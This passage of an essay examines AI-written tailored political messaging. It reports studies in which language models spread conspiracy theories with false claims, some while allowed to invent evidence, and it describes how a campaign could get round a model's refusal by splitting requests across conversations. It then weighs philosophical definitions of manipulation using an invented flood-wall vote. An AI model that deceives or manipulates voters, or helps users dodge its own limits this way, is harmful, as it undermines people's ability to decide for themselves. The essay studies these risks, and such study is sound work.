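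The campaign could get into more trouble over how it chooses a tone for each reader. The policy forbids most systems that infer people's emotions, as well as tracking people's online activities without their consent. Using Claude to monitor voters' posts and work out who was angry that week would probably break both rules. The campaign would not break either rule by sorting voters by registered party and guessing.

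Anthropic says it rarely sees misuse. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002 percent of 250,000 conversations from one week contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That is about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower. After the election, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) again called misuse rare.

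The October figure covers the consumer app, while a company that sends campaign texts would normally connect its own software to a model. The figure also counts only what the rules forbid, so it would not include a staff member's request for an angrier draft of a truthful leaflet.

### An accuracy rule and conspiracy theories

Company rules can have large effects when a model follows them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) showed this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Afterwards, the researchers told participants when the model had deceived them and had the model correct its false claims.

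The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the third, which had 818 participants, the researchers told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
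| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, but one added instruction reduced the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by more than 60 percent. The instruction had no statistically significant effect on the model's power to argue against them. The experiments being compared recruited participants separately, so the comparison is slightly weaker than a randomised one, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

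Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model would not argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be +4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the others, compared with 11.9 for the standard model. By these figures, a little more than half of the drop came from weaker arguments, and the rest from the model not arguing for the theory.

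In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested four newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14 points because it usually argued against the theory. Of its claims, 3.6 percent were false, compared with 41 percent for Claude and more than 80 percent for Gemini and Grok. A company can evidently build a model that resists such requests, but most leading companies had not done so by early 2026.

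An accuracy rule would do very little about the two leaflets. About 91 percent of the conspiracy theories were false, so a model limited to the truth had few facts to use in arguing for them. The Measure 12 campaign has plenty of facts, and so do its opponents, who can point to the cost and five years of roadworks. The rule would probably affect a campaign like this about as little as it affected the model that argued against conspiracy theories.

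A model can also mislead people with true statements. Even the model with the accuracy rule raised belief in conspiracy theories, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard model raised belief by 11.5 points, nearly as much as the average. A leaflet that appeals to anxiety could mislead people in a similar way by describing what lead does to children without mentioning how much lead is in the county's water.

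The rule applies even less to tone, because "that is a disgrace" is neither accurate nor inaccurate. It would help only where the emotion depends on a false claim. For example, if a model made the leaflet angrier by falsely alleging that officials had stolen the repair money, a fact-check could catch it.

A company could instead tell its models to refuse to write messages that appeal to different emotions in different parties' voters. A campaign could get around this by asking for an angry leaflet in one conversation and an anxious one in another, without saying who would read them. Its staff would then match the leaflets to the voters.

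## When tailoring becomes manipulation

OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU all forbid some kinds of manipulation, so the scope of their rules depends on how manipulation is defined. Philosophers have proposed several competing definitions. They mostly agree on whether a campaign that lies to voters is manipulative, but disagree about one that tells the truth in whatever tone will work best.

### Five messages to a worried parent

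Suppose a town is voting on Measure 9, an invented proposal to raise the flood wall beside a primary school. In any year there is a 1 in 50 chance that the river will reach the school, and a higher wall would cut this to 1 in 500. The campaign wants the vote of a woman who worries about the river and whose child has just started at the school. It could send her any of these messages:

| Version | What the campaign sends |
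|---|---|
| Plain | "Measure 9 would raise the wall beside the school. The yearly chance of a flood there would fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, for $8 a month per household." |
| Worried | The same facts, after the line "When it rains hard, we think about the children in that building." |
| Angry | The same facts, plus "The other party laughs at families like yours. Show them on election day." The other party has taken no position on the measure. |
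| False partisan | The same facts, plus "I've belonged to your party all my life, and I'm voting yes." The sender belongs to the other party. |
| Distress | Word for word the worried version. The campaign sends it only because a model inferred from her posts that she is anxious and sleeping badly, and predicted that this tone would win her vote. |

The worried and distress versions have the same text, so if only one is manipulative, it must be because of how the campaign chose it.

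### Influence that the reader cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by thinking about what had affected them. The weakness may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or one particular to that person, such as a fear or a money problem.

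By this definition, neither the plain version nor the worried one is manipulative. The parent can see that the worried version appeals to her worry, and she can consider whether that worry is reasonable. The false-partisan version is manipulative because its lie exploits her trust in her own side, and Susser and colleagues count deception as a way of hiding an influence.

So is the distress version. She can see the worried tone but not the inference about her sleep. Susser and colleagues give a very similar example, in which a psychiatrist advertises only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

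The angry version is a problem for this account because its anger is in plain view, and a parent who sees that the campaign is trying to rile her may get riled anyway. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, raises a similar objection with the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and hinted that Barry Goldwater would start a war. People often cite it as a classic case of political manipulation, though its appeal to fear was open.

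In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her emotions, but who still comes away resenting the media and the left. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it no longer counts as manipulation once the victim sees through it. Whether the campaign manipulated the parent would then depend on how alert she was.

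Susser and colleagues say a campaign that tries to hide its influence and fails has still attempted manipulation. But that doesn't cover a campaign that never tried to hide anything.

### Emotions that do not fit

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines acting manipulatively as trying to move someone away from certain ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

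Two of Noggle's examples resemble the angry version. In one, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her when only disappointment makes sense. In the other, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack knows that Jill gives in more easily when she is anxious, so he reminds her that she may lose her job. The angry version likewise stirs up an emotion that has nothing to do with floods, and it makes the other party's rudeness seem relevant to a decision about a wall. Whether the parent notices this doesn't affect whether the message is manipulative.

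The worried version is acceptable if the worry fits the risk. Noggle says that someone who vividly describes starving children, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, is not manipulating the listener. For a child who spends six years at the school, the chance of at least one flood there is

$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 0.11$$

without the new wall, and about 0.01 with it. Worrying about an 11 percent chance is hardly a mistake, although some of those floods would come at night or in the holidays, when the building is empty. A message that suggested the children would probably drown would go well beyond what the figures support.

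Noggle judges manipulation by the sender's own standards, as people do with lying. Someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Whether the distress version is manipulative therefore depends on what the campaign thinks of the parent's state of mind. Staff are manipulating her if they think she already worries too much and want her to worry more, but not if they think her worry is about right. If nobody at the campaign has considered the question, it is hard to find any intention to lead her astray, and Noggle's account gives little basis for criticizing them.

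The main objection to Noggle's account is that it excuses too much when the speaker is sincere. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who spreads racial fear is not acting manipulatively, although he may be doing something worse. Likewise, a campaign manager who honestly believes that every vote should punish the other party could send an angry version of a message without manipulating anyone.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that other philosophers ask instead whether the emotion is actually inappropriate, whatever the sender thinks. This test is difficult to apply to political messages because someone has to decide how angry voters ought to be, and elections are largely about that question.

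### Not caring about reasons

Klenk thinks manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person may have to do so. A useful test is whether a campaign would still have sent its message if the message did nothing to help a voter see why she might vote as the campaign wants.

The distress version fails this test because the campaign chose the tone only for its predicted effect. The angry and false-partisan versions fail too. The worried version passes if the campaign chose the tone because a bare "1 in 50" means little to a busy reader and the opening line helps her see what is at stake.

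The plain version gives the parent a reason in every sentence, but it is still manipulative by Klenk's definition if the campaign sent it only because it won the most votes in testing and would have swapped it for anything that scored higher. Selecting drafts only for persuasiveness can still produce messages with plenty of reasons, as it did in the British chatbot experiments.

Critics can therefore object that Klenk's definition covers far too much, including most selling. Klenk accepts this and treats "manipulative" as a neutral description, so a manipulative act can be permissible. This avoids condemning ordinary selling, but it also means that calling the distress version manipulative doesn't settle whether the campaign did something wrong.

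The account does have an advantage when software makes the choices. In a later version, the "indifference view" described in Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, manipulation depends on the function an influence serves, even if no person or machine intended the result. This version could apply to a system that chooses a tone for each voter with no human involved.

### A definition for AI systems

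*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) is mainly for companies that build AI systems. It defines a model's output as rationally persuasive if it influences people through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits mental biases and shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make people's decision-making worse.

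They also separate harm caused by the outcome from harm done by the process. The plain version could lead to a bad outcome if the town needed the money more urgently for something else, but it would not damage the parent's ability to decide. Manipulation damages that ability even when the decision turns out well.

El-Sayed and colleagues rank methods of persuasion by how likely they are to harm the process. Deception and manipulative strategies carry the highest risk. The false-partisan version misrepresents the sender's identity, and the angry version sets "us" against "them", so both belong in this group. Building trust and rapport carries an intermediate risk, partly because an AI system can give a false impression of having feelings. Personalisation carries the lowest risk.

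The distress version is hard to place in this ranking. El-Sayed and colleagues think personalisation does little harm by itself, but warn that it can make manipulation more effective, for instance when a model sends frightening messages to people prone to anxiety. They define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, and this message does neither. The message is probably still manipulative by their main definition if the campaign is counting on an exhausted reader to think less carefully about the price.

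They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because many real messages contain both. Their list of manipulative strategies is also too broad, since it includes stimulating negative emotions, which any honest flood warning does. Noggle argued in 1996 against defining manipulation by a list of techniques, because the same technique can mislead one person and help another.

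The table shows where the accounts disagree:

| Version | Susser and colleagues | Noggle (1996) | Klenk | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No | Only if chosen purely for its effect | No |
| Worried | No | No, if the sender thinks the worry fits | No, if chosen to make the risk clear | Probably not |
| Angry | Only if its influence is hidden | Yes, unless the sender thinks the anger fits | Yes | Yes |
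| False partisan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distress | Yes | Depends on what the sender thinks of her worry | Yes | Probably |

Simon draws a simpler distinction between giving people reasons they can inspect and deceiving them. This clearly rules out the false-partisan version, but the angry version is hard to classify because it neither deceives the parent nor gives her a reason to want a wall.

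### The case for matching tone

Many people would say that the worried version needs no defence. A flat tone can mislead as well as an emotional one. If a friend told her about the flood risk in a flat voice, the parent might reasonably conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

Emotions also help people think. Noggle points out that fear makes a person pay attention to an approaching tornado, and El-Sayed and colleagues agree that good reasoning takes emotions into account. A ban on emotional appeals would rule out graphic smoking warnings. It would also rule out a lot of moral persuasion, which works by asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour.

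Speakers have long adapted to their audiences, a practice Kellogg Insight traces back to Aristotle. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that personalising an argument can be a duty, and that arguing in terms the listener can't understand is not rational persuasion. In their example, someone recommending a train over a car gives each listener the more useful of two true reasons, mentioning its speed to a person in a hurry and its lower emissions to a person worried about the climate.

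Some philosophers deny that manipulation is usually wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen argues that it is not typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation, as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable.

Charges of manipulation can also be condescending. The encyclopedia describes a critic who accused two economists of seeing manipulation wherever poorer people made choices the economists disapproved of. Opponents of Measure 9 could likewise dismiss every parent who voted for it as manipulated.

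These are good arguments, and they defend the worried version, but not the false-partisan version or the angry one, whose anger has no connection with the wall. They also support matching tone to a reader's circumstances more strongly than matching it to their party. A parent at the school has more to fear from the river than a childless voter on a hill, but Democrats and Republicans on the same street face the same danger.

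A campaign could reply that several emotions may fit the same facts. If the council has put off the wall for ten years, worry about the river and anger at the council are both reasonable, and the campaign can stress whichever one a reader is more likely to respond to. This reply is fair if the campaign is willing to defend both messages to both groups of readers.

The political theorist Keith Dowding has a stricter ideal of democratic debate, in which, according to the encyclopedia's summary, speakers may not appeal to emotions they don't share. A campaign manager who felt calm about the river could not send even the worried version. That seems too demanding, since it would also stop a calm doctor from making a patient worry about a real danger.

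A weaker defence is that every message has some tone, so the campaign may as well choose the one that works. Supporters of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, often argue this way. The encyclopedia compares the situation to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but it is still wrong for one of them to use the crowding to push a job rival out of the door.

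### Scale, private data and sincerity

If matching tone is acceptable when a neighbour does it, critics need to explain why it should be different when a model does it for a million voters. They usually point to scale, the use of private data or the absence of a sincere speaker.

Scale alone does not make an acceptable message manipulative. Sending the worried version to every parent at the school gives each of them the same facts and fair warning. But scale does make people less likely to catch a bad message. One person reading a message a minute would need more than eight years of full-time work to read a million individually written emails. El-Sayed and colleagues give this lack of human review as a reason for caution. Private messages also lack the restraint that a mixed audience puts on a speaker.

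Scale also adds up small harms, though the gain from tailoring so far looks small as well.

Private data makes a bigger moral difference. Susser and colleagues worry that data collection reveals a person's weaknesses and when she is most susceptible. They cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them.

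Still, using private knowledge is not always wrong. A friend who knows that the parent is sleeping badly might choose gentler words. The campaign could likewise send her the plain version or leave her alone. The distress version is objectionable because the campaign learned that she was struggling and treated this as an opportunity.

It may also wrong her for a reason unrelated to its tone. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues, according to the encyclopedia, that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. If the parent has a right not to have campaigns search her posts for signs of distress, the campaign violated that right before it wrote the message.

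The absence of a sincere speaker matters most when a message describes the sender's feelings. "We think about the children in that building" is true if the people running the campaign do think about them, and a model that drafts the line is doing what speechwriters have always done. If nobody at the campaign has thought about the children, the line is false, whether a model or a human copywriter wrote it. A sentence such as "a flood could reach the school while your child is inside" makes no claim about the sender, so it only needs to be accurate.

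A chatbot that talks to the parent on its own is a harder case, because no person approves each sentence. The encyclopedia discusses a system that tries out different content and keeps whatever makes people more likely to vote for a candidate. Such a system might settle on methods that anyone would call manipulative in a human, without its designers intending or foreseeing this.

Some philosophers argue that manipulation requires intention, so machines cannot manipulate, or can do so only in a looser sense. Others blame designers who took too little care to prevent it. The second view is more useful for judging political campaigns because it leaves someone responsible. If a campaign tells a chatbot to win votes by whatever means work, it can't escape blame by saying it never asked for manipulation.

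### Messages that fail to persuade

If the parent reads the angry version, rolls her eyes and throws it away, Noggle would still say that the campaign acted manipulatively, just as a lie nobody believes is still a lie. Klenk would agree, because his definition concerns how the campaign chose its method. Susser and colleagues would say the campaign had at most tried to manipulate her. They disagree mainly about what to call "manipulation", and all of them could still criticise the campaign.

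Critics can therefore fault a campaign without showing that its messages work. But their criticism has to be about what the campaign did, and it is not evidence that voters were harmed. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, meaning able to make her own decisions. They say experiments are needed to find out whether manipulative technology weakens that ability.

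It makes sense to ask separately what the campaign intended, what method it used and what effect the message had. Each question needs different evidence.

Intent is usually the hardest to establish. Noggle notes that to judge whether person A manipulated person B's anger, an observer would have to know how angry A thought B should be, how angry A thought B already was, and what effect A expected to have. With a language model, some of this may be in writing. An instruction such as "this reader is anxious, so increase the urgency" is much clearer evidence than observers normally have of a speaker's motives. An instruction to write in a worried tone, with no mention of the reader's state, could have produced either the worried version or the distress version.

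To judge the method, an investigator needs the message, the facts of the case and a record of the data the campaign used. An investigator who has only the text can see that the angry version brings in an irrelevant grievance, but can't tell the worried version from the distress version. Recognizing the false partisan also requires knowing which party the sender belongs to.

Persuasion experiments measure how much a message changes opinions, but this doesn't show whether the message was manipulative. Before a vote on a flood wall, a plain message might move a parent's opinion by 10 points because it told her something important, while a manipulative version that played on distress moved it by 1. An experiment on manipulation would have to check whether the message made readers' decisions worse. Researchers could ask readers afterwards how likely a flood is and what the wall would cost, and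 compare their answers with the true figures. They could also tell readers how the campaign had chosen the tone, and see whether they still stood by their vote.

If the wall gets built and later keeps the river out of the school, the distress version will have helped the parent get something she wanted. Susser and colleagues would still say that it harmed her, because it interfered with how she made the decision. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify such a harm, for example when manipulation is the only way to save someone's life. A frightening message sent at 2 a.m. because the river is about to overflow could meet that standard, but one about a ballot measure almost never will, because there are weeks to make the case openly.
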